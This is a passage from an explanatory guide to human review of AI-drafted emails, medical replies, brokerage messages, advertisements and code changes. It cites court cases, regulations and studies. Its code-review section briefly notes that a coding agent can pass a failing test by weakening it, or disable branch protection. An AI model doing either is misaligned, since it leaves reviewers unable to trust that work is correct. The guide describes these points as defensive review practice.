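Sorting emails by type can make thorough review practical. Suppose the shop's 200 daily emails consist of 120 routine messages, 70 that make commitments and 10 sensitive ones. If the commitment drafts are wrong as often as the refund replies in the earlier example (9%), Lijo's formula again gives 1.65 minutes of checking per draft. If 10% of the sensitive drafts are wrong and each error that escapes review takes up ten hours, the formula gives 4.1 minutes per draft.

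Under the formula, routine drafts with a 1% error rate and a loss of 20 minutes per error need no checking. A person must still approve each one, and could check the recipient and the main fact in ten seconds. The day's checking then takes just under three hours. All these inputs are invented. The result also depends on correct sorting, because a refund promise filed as routine gets only ten seconds. The shop should therefore give a random sample of routine messages the full review to learn how many are misclassified.

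### Who pays for a wrong answer

An answer to a general question can commit a company just as a refund email can. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, concerned a chatbot answer that no employee had reviewed. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a traveller could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt flew and then applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

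The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answer accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal did not treat the answer as a contract.

Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

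A small-claims decision from one Canadian province doesn't bind courts elsewhere. But the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, applies a similar principle. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI generated them.

The chatbot answered the right person on the right subject and linked to the right page, but its answer included one false condition that a review gate would have had to catch. An automated check for a source link would have passed the answer, and so might a reviewer working from memory, since a 90-day limit sounds like a real airline rule. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to open the bereavement policy and compare it with the answer's wording about travel already taken. A list of what replies to bereavement enquiries must contain would also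 have exposed the error, if the list included "apply before you travel".

A reviewer's approval alone would not have protected the airline. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so a record that the reviewer checked the message against the policy might help its defense, but approval without a check probably would not. In either case, the customer would have bought a ticket relying on a false statement.

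### Which drafts clinicians use

The best field data on reviewed messages come from hospitals, where patients write to their clinicians through a secure website and an AI drafts the replies. Chen and colleagues examined 1,570 such drafts from Stanford, written between October 2024 and January 2025, but do not name the model that wrote them. Stanford's earlier pilot used GPT-4, so the model may well be of that generation, and current models would probably make fewer errors.

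The clinicians used only 132 of the drafts (8%) and discarded the other 1,438. An AI checker, which could see how clinicians had answered similar messages, counted the errors in both groups. It found 36 errors in the used drafts, an average of 0.27 per draft, and 989 in the discarded drafts, an average of 0.69.

The used drafts were much less likely to have conspicuous faults. They were 8.0 percentage points less likely to answer the patient's question incompletely and 4.0 points less likely to lack empathy. Including another patient's data and using a wrong name in the greeting were each over two points less common.

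Some omissions were more common in the drafts that clinicians used. Failure to escalate the case was 1.1 points more common, missing advice on what to do if symptoms got worse 0.4 points, and failure to mention other possible diagnoses 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that clinicians reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtler ones.

That explanation is plausible, but these differences are tiny. Among 132 drafts, 1.1 percentage points is one or two drafts, which could easily be chance. The stronger finding is that clinicians mostly used the better drafts, but even that doesn't show that they caught errors, because some may have ignored drafts without reading them. The study also counted errors before clinicians edited the drafts, so it can't show how many reached patients. In the Biro study, where researchers knew which drafts were faulty, most errors got through review.

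The checker's counts are rough too. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts found at least one error in 57, while the checker found errors in 36. The two agreed on the exact set of errors in only half of the drafts. The checker often missed breaches of the hospital's own working practices, many of them unwritten. If the errors in the used drafts were mostly subtle, the checker probably missed more of them than in the other drafts, and the true gap between the groups would be smaller than the measured one (0.27 versus 0.69).

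A help desk has unwritten rules, such as "never quote a repair date before the workshop confirms it". An automated checker or a new employee can't apply such a rule until someone adds it to the checklist.

### Time saved and time spent

Someone has to read AI drafts before they are sent, so they save less time than their speed suggests. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) studied 75 healthcare staff at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. The AI also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply, which gave staff more to read for no benefit.

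TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that staff who started from a draft replied about 20 seconds faster, a saving of 7%. But the researchers estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone, and they could not tell how often staff read drafts without using them.

A rough calculation shows how reading unused drafts could take more time than the used ones save. Suppose a patient's message takes 20 seconds to read and the draft takes another 27. A nurse who reads every draft and uses one in five saves 20 seconds on that one but spends 108 seconds reading the other four. She would have to use more than 57% of the drafts to save time overall. Mandal's team suggests generating drafts only for the kinds of message where staff are likely to use them. At a help desk, that would mean starting with routine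 messages and common refund cases.

Other hospital studies found little or no time saving. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024), which covered 122 physicians in San Diego, found that those with AI drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found no change in reading or writing time in a Stanford pilot, but clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, perhaps because editing is less tiring than writing.

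*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It found that in real use, clinicians adopted few drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) estimated how much editing AI drafts would need. They used software to compare the drafts, sentence by sentence, with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. The best commercial model they tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro with guidance on what a good reply covers. By this estimate, clinicians could keep 20% of its drafts, and the drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians had written.

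Combining the two measures, the researchers estimate that the best drafts would cut clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%, compared with 24% for a reply written by another clinician. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences of judgement between competent people rather than faults in the drafts. The method did not measure anyone's time, and it counts every difference as an edit, though a clinician might happily send a sound reply that she would have written differently.

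The study's comparison of the replies' content is more useful to a reviewer. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special guidance did so in 2% of theirs. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for the clinicians. So the models tended to answer when a clinician would have asked for more information. A customer who writes "my order is wrong, I want my money back" may likewise need a question first, such as which item was wrong. A reviewer should check whether the company knows enough to answer before checking whether the draft's answer is right.

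Reply suggestions have produced larger gains in customer service. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long randomised experiment by Zhang and Narayandas with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Agents who saw AI suggestions replied 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions. The researchers estimate that a brand-new agent would reply about 70% faster with suggestions.

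The gains depended on the customer's problem. Suggestions noticeably improved customers' mood when they wanted to cancel a subscription, because they helped agents find the reason and offer alternatives. They barely helped with repeat complaints, since a kinder message doesn't fix a delivery that keeps failing. When a chatbot had already failed the customer, a very fast reply from a human agent made matters worse because the customer suspected another bot, while slower replies improved the customer's mood.

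The summary reports speed, quality scores and mood, but not how often agents sent a wrong suggestion. This omission matters for new agents, who gain the most speed but know the policies least well, so they are the least able to recognise a wrong suggestion. At first, a manager could let them approve routine messages and have an experienced colleague review any draft that makes a commitment to the customer.

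### Approval before use at US brokerages

Rules requiring US brokerage firms to approve certain messages before use predate AI drafting. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, the level of review depends mainly on who receives a message and how many recipients there are. A written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a registered principal, a supervisor with the right licence, must approve it before use. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the firm must supervise and review, though it need not read every item before sending it.

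The rule exempts some retail communications from prior approval, including posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither make a financial recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. All communications must still be fair and balanced, and a firm may not omit a material fact if doing so would make the message misleading.

Under FINRA guidance from May 2024, the same categories apply to a chatbot's messages, which may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. An AI-drafted answer to one client's question would therefore usually count as correspondence. If the firm sent the same text to 26 clients in a month to promote a fund, a principal would have to approve it first. The moderate tier is stricter about individual messages and requires approval even for a reply to one customer.

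Licensed approvers also miss faults, according to FINRA's figures. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first use and found 10% noncompliant. Of the 4,501 that firms had to file before first use, 24% were noncompliant. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so all of these should already have passed one review. The figures include technical slips, and a catch rate can't be calculated from them because nobody counted the faults that principals corrected before filing.

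New firms did far worse, with FINRA finding that 69% of their 1,295 first-year filings broke the rules. Inexperience with the rules is a likely reason, which suggests that reviewers need practice as well as a licence.

In July 2026, FINRA asked for comments on a proposal to drop its blanket requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead decide, through written procedures, which communications need that approval. FINRA gives the speed and volume of AI-generated messages as one reason for the change. Firms that don't review everything in advance would have to train their staff, monitor what goes out and keep evidence that the procedures work. The standards for content would stay the same.

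The comment period on the proposed change closed on 11 September 2026, and principals must keep approving retail communications unless the change takes effect. In October, regulators approved a separate amendment on targeted returns, as Almazora (2026) reports in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*.

The proposal would let firms spend more of their reviewers' time on risky messages, but it would also let a firm that wants to save money decide what counts as risky. Later checks can't fully make up for a bad decision, because investors could act on a misleading message before it is checked. In 2025, FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review communications filed after first use.

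FINRA's guidance also allows AI to help with the review. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA greatly expanded the generative AI section of its oversight report in December 2025. In the July notice, FINRA refers to that report and says AI communication tools can be part of a firm's supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them.

The proposal lists eight factors for deciding how closely to review a message, and most would also help a shop sort its emails:

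- how complex the product is, and how well the firm knows it
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message
- whether it makes a recommendation or promotes something
- whether it promotes another company's product
- whether it seems tailored to a particular person or audience
- whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
- how the firm will distribute it
- whether earlier reviews found problems with similar messages

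The last factor would let the classes change with experience. If reviewers keep finding wrong dates in delivery updates, the shop can move those updates out of the routine class until it fixes the cause.

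## How should AI-made marketing content be reviewed?

An advertisement makes claims to thousands of people at once, so a reviewer has to check each factual claim against evidence, rather than against one customer's account as with a refund email. The company must already hold that evidence when the advertisement runs.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, has long required this. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) reasoned that an objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. An advertiser without one breaks the law even if the claim later turns out to be true, though later evidence may persuade the FTC to drop a case or narrow an order. The duty covers both express and implied claims, and it applies to advertising agencies too.

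What counts as a reasonable basis depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts would expect. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" needs test results that support the claim. Under the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, claims about health or safety need competent and reliable scientific evidence.

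### A coat advertisement, claim by claim

Suppose the shop asks an AI to advertise its £85 coat, and the AI writes:

> Tests prove this coat keeps you dry all day. Now £85, 30% less than other waterproof coats. "I walked to work in it all winter and never got wet." Priya, Leeds

The reviewer splits the text into factual claims, looks for the shop's evidence for each, and then keeps, qualifies or removes the claim.

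| Claim | Evidence the shop holds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tests prove the coat keeps its wearer dry all day | A laboratory report in which the coat kept out heavy rain for two hours | Qualify |
| The coat costs 30% less than other waterproof coats | Prices of three rival coats, noted in March | Remove |
| Priya wore it all winter and never got wet | Her review on the shop's website: "Warm and light. Good for my walk to work." | Use her real words |

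The laboratory report is genuine, but it supports a claim of two hours of dryness, not a day. A reviewer who only confirmed that a report existed would have approved the claim. The reviewer has to read the report and compare its product, test conditions and result with the wording of the advertisement.

The price comparison was correct in March, when the rival coats cost £110, £120 and £135, an average of about £122. When the reviewer looks up today's prices, the £110 coat is on sale for £80. The average is now about £112, so the saving is 24%, and one of the "other waterproof coats" is cheaper than the shop's. She could name the three coats and give the date, but the comparison would soon be out of date again, so she removes it. She also removes the word "now", because it implies that the shop's coat used to cost more, which it didn't.

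Priya is a real customer, but the AI has embellished her review. The FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials, attached to its *Warning Letter* (2025), bans testimonials that misrepresent whether a person exists, whether they used the product or what happened when they did. FTC staff add, in their answers to businesses' questions, that a customer review becomes a testimonial once a company features it in an advertisement. The company then loses the protection it has for merely hosting reviews.

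A claim can need evidence even when it comes from a genuine quotation. If Priya had written that she never got wet, the advertisement would still imply that the coat keeps people dry all winter, and the shop's only evidence is a two-hour test.

The corrected advertisement reads:

> This coat kept out heavy rain for two hours in a laboratory test. £85. "Warm and light. Good for my walk to work." Priya, Leeds

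It is less exciting, but the shop can support every word. To save work next time, the shop can keep a list of approved claims, each with its evidence and an expiry date, and tell the AI to use only those. The reviewer still has to check the wording, because the AI might shorten "for two hours in a laboratory test" to "in tests".

### Unsupported claims and fake reviews in the United States

In April 2026, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements for children and teenagers, of making unsupported claims and using fake reviews. The company advertised its product as "The Only Supplement Clinically Proven to Help Height Growth". That line contains three claims: the supplement helps children grow, clinical research has proved it, and no other supplement has such proof.

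According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale*, the FTC alleged that the company relied on a single six-month study of 32 participants, which it had sponsored. Such a study is weak evidence for "proven" and could hardly establish "only". A reviewer who asked for the evidence behind each of the three claims would have seen the problem before publication.

The FTC also alleged that employees had written several thousand of the five-star reviews on TruHeight's website, that customers got free or discounted products for five-star reviews, and that fake profiles run by bots posted software-generated comments. *FTC Takes TruHeight's Growth Claims Down a Few Pegs*, from the watchdog TINA.org, attributes the fabricated reviews to "employees or AI chatbots", but the FTC's announcements don't mention chatbots.

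The FTC has since finalized its settlement with TruHeight. The order sets a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two owners will pay only $750,000 because they can't afford the rest. In NutraIngredients' *FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims* (2026), a co-founder said the company had always aimed to base its products and messaging on scientific research.

Knowingly breaking the reviews rule can cost up to $53,088 per violation. The rule took effect in October 2024, but enforcement was slow to start. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes ten warning letters in December 2025, then the TruHeight case, then a May 2026 lawsuit against a company accused of posting five-star reviews for home repair businesses that didn't exist. In November 2026, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, including that it suppressed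 negative reviews, according to Newsroom America.

The FTC has become more lenient towards the makers of AI writing tools. In 2024 it barred Rytr, whose service could generate detailed reviews from very little input, from selling any service for writing reviews, but it set that order aside in December 2025. According to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), it did so because the tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft that a customer could edit, and because nobody had shown that its users published the reviews. A shop that publishes an invented review therefore shouldn't expect the FTC to hold the toolmaker responsible.

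### What a text review misses

An AI-made image can misrepresent a product even when the text beside it is accurate. It might show the coat with a deeper hood than the real one has, or show a hiker staying dry in it through a day-long storm. The reviewer should compare the image with the coat itself, because a written description won't mention every pocket and seam.

If an image shows a person, the reviewer should ask whether that person is real and, if so, see their written consent. An "AI" label doesn't replace consent. *AI labels won't save public figure impersonators from Google Ads suspension* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google suspends advertisers without warning for using AI likenesses to impersonate public figures, even if they label the image. Under the FTC staff's guidance, a company also breaks the reviews rule if it makes a celebrity's avatar praise a product without the celebrity's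 permission and reasonable consumers would believe the endorsement.

An AI-made face can also make a harmless quotation misleading. If the shop puts an AI-made woman beside Priya's words, most people will assume she is Priya. FTC staff say the rule allows an AI avatar to present a genuine testimonial. But the avatar could still be deceptive under general advertising law. The shop would be safer using a photograph that Priya has agreed to, or no face at all.

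An advertisement can break the rules because of how an AI-made character looks. In September 2026, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority banned a TikTok advertisement for the betting company Midnite because its AI-made character looked under 25. Tupikova (2026), in *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character*, reports that the marketing affiliate behind the advertisement argued that the man wasn't real and so had no age. The regulator judged him by his youthful appearance, so a reviewer who saw only the script would have had no reason to object.

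Copyright is harder to check, because an image doesn't show what it was copied from. The reviewer needs the prompt, any reference pictures staff uploaded, and the tool's terms on commercial use. A prompt that names a film character or a living illustrator is a warning sign. A reverse image search can find close copies of pictures already online, though it may miss a copied character in a new pose.

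### Approving a template instead of every variant

AI makes it cheap to produce a different advertisement for each group of customers. Suppose the shop has five headlines, four pictures, six offers and ten opening lines, each for a different group. These combine into 1,200 advertisements. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 20 hours to read them all, and she would probably miss more errors as she went on because the advertisements are nearly identical.

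The alternative is to approve the template and its 25 permitted values. At ten minutes per value, this takes just over four hours and gives each value far more scrutiny than a quick read of the full advertisements would. The values need that scrutiny because a mistake in a single offer would appear in 200 advertisements.

The main weakness of template approval is that two values can each be acceptable but false together. The headline "Our lightest coat" may be accurate, but not above a picture of the heaviest one. The shop should write rules that block known conflicts, then check finished advertisements for others. Software can choose 60 of the 1,200 advertisements so that every pair of values appears together at least once, and the reviewer can read those in an hour. Both steps together take a little over five hours instead of 20. She could still miss a conflict that arises only when three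 values appear together.

The reviewer also has to consider who will receive each value. "Still looking for a maternity coat?" is harmless on its own but cruel to a customer who has had a miscarriage. She can't tell this from the advertisement alone, so she must also review the rule that selects the recipients.

Template approval works only if the software can do nothing except combine approved values, because the reviewer has then seen every sentence and picture that a customer could receive. If the AI writes new sentences for each customer after approval, nobody has reviewed them, so the shop must either have someone approve each variant or treat the use as high-risk. Approving each variant is practical for 20 advertisements, and sensible where one mistake could do serious harm.

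### When EU law requires a label on text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that use AI to disclose when certain published text is AI-made. They must also disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that people could mistake for authentic. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

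The text rule covers AI-generated or AI-altered text that an organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude advertisements and product descriptions from this rule unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The shop can publish AI-written text about the coat's price and its rain test without a label. If the text claims that the coat's recycled fabric is better for the environment, the rule probably applies.

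Even then, the shop doesn't need a label if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has had control over it. Section 6.2.3 of the guidelines defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. An editor must have real power to approve, change or reject the text on its substance.

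A spelling check doesn't qualify, nor does an automated review, a quick approval without engagement, or an editorial policy that nobody applies. An employee who approves 50 sustainability claims with one click therefore doesn't qualify for the exception. The claim-by-claim method should satisfy the fact-checking requirement if the reviewer understands the subject, which for the recycled coat means being able to judge the supplier's evidence about the fabric.

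The exception also lapses if an AI makes a substantive change after the review. A review gate that ties approval to one exact version protects against this. The exception probably still applies if software inserts approved values into a template, because the AI writes nothing new, but it would lapse if an AI reworded a sustainability claim for each audience.

The person or company with editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Under the guidelines, their identity and contact details should be public and easy to find, for example in a website's legal information.

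The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026) requires signatories outside the media to have a written policy for review. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the procedures and staff that ensure adequate review before publication. These signatories don't have to document each review. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

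Companies that don't sign the code must find another way to show that they comply, and the guidelines suggest comparing their own measures with the code's. A company would still be wise to keep a short record of each review, since a general policy is weak evidence that anyone checked a particular claim.

The guidelines don't bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The boundary for advertising is also vague. For example, a company could reasonably treat a claim that a coat has reflective strips as either a plain product description or a safety claim. The simplest solution is to fact-check the claim properly, which the company should do anyway.

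### Why reviewed deepfakes still need a label

Human review doesn't remove the duty to label a deepfake. The human-review exception covers only text, so the shop must label a realistic AI-made video of a celebrity wearing its coat even if three people have checked the video and the celebrity has agreed to it.

Under the guidelines, content is a deepfake if the person, object or event it shows could plausibly exist and the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful. It does not have to copy a real person, and the advertiser does not have to intend to deceive anyone. The table applies the guidelines to common kinds of advertising.

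| Content | Is a label required? |
|---|---|
| AI-written text about price or ordinary performance | No |
| AI-written sustainability claim that nobody has reviewed | Yes |
| The same claim after a qualifying review, with someone editorially responsible | No |
| Realistic AI depiction of a celebrity influencer | Yes, even after review |
| AI product image that makes the product look better than it is | Yes, even after review |
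| Real car against an AI-made background | No, unless it misleads people about the car |
| AI-made mice arguing about cheese | No |

A label doesn't make misleading advertising lawful. If the AI-made picture shows a hood that the coat doesn't have, the shop should replace the picture. The guidelines also state that copyright, trademark and personality rights still apply to labelled content.

Works that are evidently creative or satirical get a lighter rule, under which the disclosure must not spoil the work. Some advertisements may qualify, but the guidelines exclude a video that only shows how a sponsored product works by having a realistic synthetic influencer try it out. They also exclude a teleshopping-style video in which AI-made customers use a product.

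For ordinary deepfakes, the code requires a visible label, based on the letters "AI", that people can notice without clicking anything. The Commission offers a free icon. The hidden, machine-readable marks that AI tools add to their output aren't enough. The duty applies to each output, so every variant that contains a deepfake needs the label. The reviewer should check that cropping for a phone screen doesn't cut off the label.

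The duty to label falls on whoever has authority over the use of the AI. A company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI isn't responsible for the label. If the company tells the agency to use an AI-made model, it may be responsible. The contract should state who adds the label. The company still has to check the advertisement's claims, so it should ask which parts are AI-made.

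In June 2026, the retail association EuroCommerce, whose members include Amazon, H&M and Ikea, asked the Commission to exempt AI-generated advertisements from the labelling rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI-Generated Ads Should Be Exempt From EU Transparency Rules, Retail Association Says* (2026). The July guidelines contain no general exemption for these advertisements.

Labels also seem to be rare. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Resemble AI study of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. About one file in 11 contained AI-made media, and 70% of that media looked designed to pass as real, but only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed the use of AI. Resemble AI sells deepfake detection tools, so it has an interest in the result, and some of the flagged files may not have needed a label. A marketing team would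 still be unwise to assume from competitors' unlabelled advertisements that the law doesn't require labels.

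## How should AI-assisted software changes be reviewed?

A code reviewer has to predict from text how software will behave when it runs, perhaps weeks after approval and under conditions the reviewer never imagined. The reviewer of an email or an advertisement, by contrast, can see exactly what the customer will see. The review gate for software therefore also needs tests and a cautious release to catch problems the reviewer misses.

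### Three points where code takes effect

AI-written code can affect outsiders when a command runs, when someone merges a change into the shared code, and when a team deploys the new version to customers.

Review should start with the commands a coding agent runs as it works, for example to install a package or query a database. If the agent has access to production systems, the live systems customers use, it can delete customer records before it has proposed any change for review. In December 2025, one cost-reporting service at Amazon Web Services failed briefly in one region, and the Financial Times later blamed AI. Amazon replied that the cause was a role with misconfigured access, and that the same problem could have happened with any tool or a manual action. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

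Once a change is merged, other developers start to build on it, and in many teams merging also triggers deployment automatically. In those teams, the approval to merge is the last human decision before the change affects customers.

Most software teams put their review gate at the merge, which is too late to stop a harmful command that an AI agent runs while working on the code. Asking developers to approve each command is weak protection, since testers in an Anthropic experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Having the agent work on an isolated copy of the code, without passwords for live systems, is safer.

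### A gate for one small change

Suppose the shop wants its website to show each customer's return deadline. A developer asks a coding agent to add this, and the agent writes code that counts 30 days from dispatch, but the policy's 30 days start at delivery. For the coat that left the warehouse on 26 February and arrived on 2 March, the page would show 28 March instead of 1 April. A customer who wanted to return it on 30 March would think she was too late.

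The agent submits its work as a pull request, which is a proposed code change. The pull request's page shows the lines added and removed, the reason for the change and the results of automated checks. Colleagues can comment on the pull request, approve it or ask for changes.

A protected branch requires every change to go through a pull request. A branch is a line of development, and the main branch holds the code that the team deploys. When the team protects it, the hosting service blocks any change that lacks the required checks and approvals. The protection should apply to administrators too, and the agent's account must not have permission to turn it off.

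Automated tests then run the new code on known cases. A test with a delivery date of 2 March and an expected deadline of 1 April would fail here and block the merge. But if the agent also wrote the test, it would probably repeat its misreading and set the expected deadline to 28 March. Someone who knows the policy should therefore set the expected results. The reviewer should read any changes to existing tests first, because an agent can get past a failing test by weakening it.

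Security scans check for passwords left in the code, risky patterns, and packages with known flaws. They would miss the wrong deadline because it is a mistake about the shop's policy.

The reviewer should be someone other than the person who directed the AI, because the mistake may have started with that person. If the developer mistakenly asked for "30 days from shipping", the code does exactly what he wanted and he will see no fault in it. Teams can miss that a rule against authors approving their own changes may treat an agent with its own account as the author, which leaves the developer free to approve the work he ordered.

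After the merge, a staged deployment gives the new version to a small share of customers first. Suppose a fault breaks the checkout on one visit in 200. If the first stage covers 500 visits, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them fails (1 − 0.995^500), and the team can stop the release. A full release to 100,000 visits would have produced about 500 failures. Staged deployment catches only faults that monitoring can detect. A wrong return deadline raises no alarm, because the page loads normally and the customer gives up.

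Rollback means restoring the previous version. A team that practises it can do it in minutes, but it doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done. If that version also sent emails with the wrong deadline or saved the wrong deadline to each order, the shop has to correct those separately. Before approving a change, the reviewer should ask what it will send, save or delete. A change that permanently deletes customer data fails the test of limited and repairable harm, so it belongs in a higher risk tier.

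### How good AI-written changes are

How much reviewers have to catch depends on how often the AI's changes are faulty. One measure of this is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version of the benchmark, in which an agent gets a real open-source project and one problem to solve without help. Graders then apply hidden tests and a list of criteria written by the project's maintainers, who decide what to merge. The criteria cover whether the change works, breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions.

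Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter. The model solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1, and the set includes security fixes and work on speed. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in November 2026, 49.1%, in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Each change earns a weighted score on the criteria, or zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. The 49.1% is the average of these scores, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Since no change can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of them must have passed every blocking criterion. If the changes that passed scored 80% on average, about 61% of all changes passed.

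The tasks are also deliberately hard, so simple changes, such as adding a date to a page, should fail less often. Scores depend heavily on difficulty. When Cognition moved from version 1.1 to 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and Gemini 4 Argon from 47.5% to 26.3%. Still, on substantial work the best public model produces many changes that a careful maintainer would send back. Cognition says this is because models struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. A reviewer who knows the project is well placed to check all three.

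### How much review these changes get

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular open-source projects on GitHub. Of these, 61.38% had no recorded review. Agents wrote 71.58% of the review comments on the rest, and a person took part in reviewing only 15.9% of all the pull requests.

More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than reviews, such as telling it to fix a formatting error. Duma and colleagues classify 18% of all comments as human review, including remarks as short as "lgtm" (looks good to me).

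Some of the changes without a recorded review may still have been read. A maintainer can read a change and approve or merge it without commenting, and the researchers couldn't distinguish that from no review at all. Human-written changes often lack a recorded review too. In the repositories where the data included both kinds, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of people's. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In the remaining repositories, 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, so the 61% figure depends heavily on which projects are in the data.

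Among reviewed changes in the same repositories, people alone reviewed 25% of those written by humans and 8% of those written by AI agents.

Review practice has also changed quickly. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked only at merged changes. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had dropped to around 14%, about the same as for human-written changes.

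Agents' changes get more independent review than human-written changes if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' changes, and the equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. A review gate should count the developer as the author, for the reason given in the deadline example.

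Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more changes now get a reviewer and each reviewer checks them less carefully.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code. The extra rounds may mean that reviewers were more careful, that the code was worse or that the agents misunderstood the comments. Only 6,519 of the conversations began with a person reviewing an agent's code, and the data exclude changes that nobody discussed.

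### Plausible code and the cost of checking it

Reviewers have traditionally treated clumsy code as a warning sign. AI-written code gives them fewer of these signs because it usually looks tidy and comes with a confidently worded description.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they start with less trust in AI-written ones. For AI-written changes, 55.2% counted working through the critical cases themselves among the evidence that would be enough for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. They also put less weight on test coverage when the change was AI-written. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one.

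Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Limiting the size of each pull request may therefore help more than adding an "AI-written" label.

Respondents to the survey were also twice as likely to pause an AI-written change because nobody clearly owned it (29.3% against 14.6%). An owner is someone who can explain the code now and repair it later. A reviewer can ask a colleague who wrote a function why it works as it does, but has to work that out alone if the developer submitted AI-written code without reading it.

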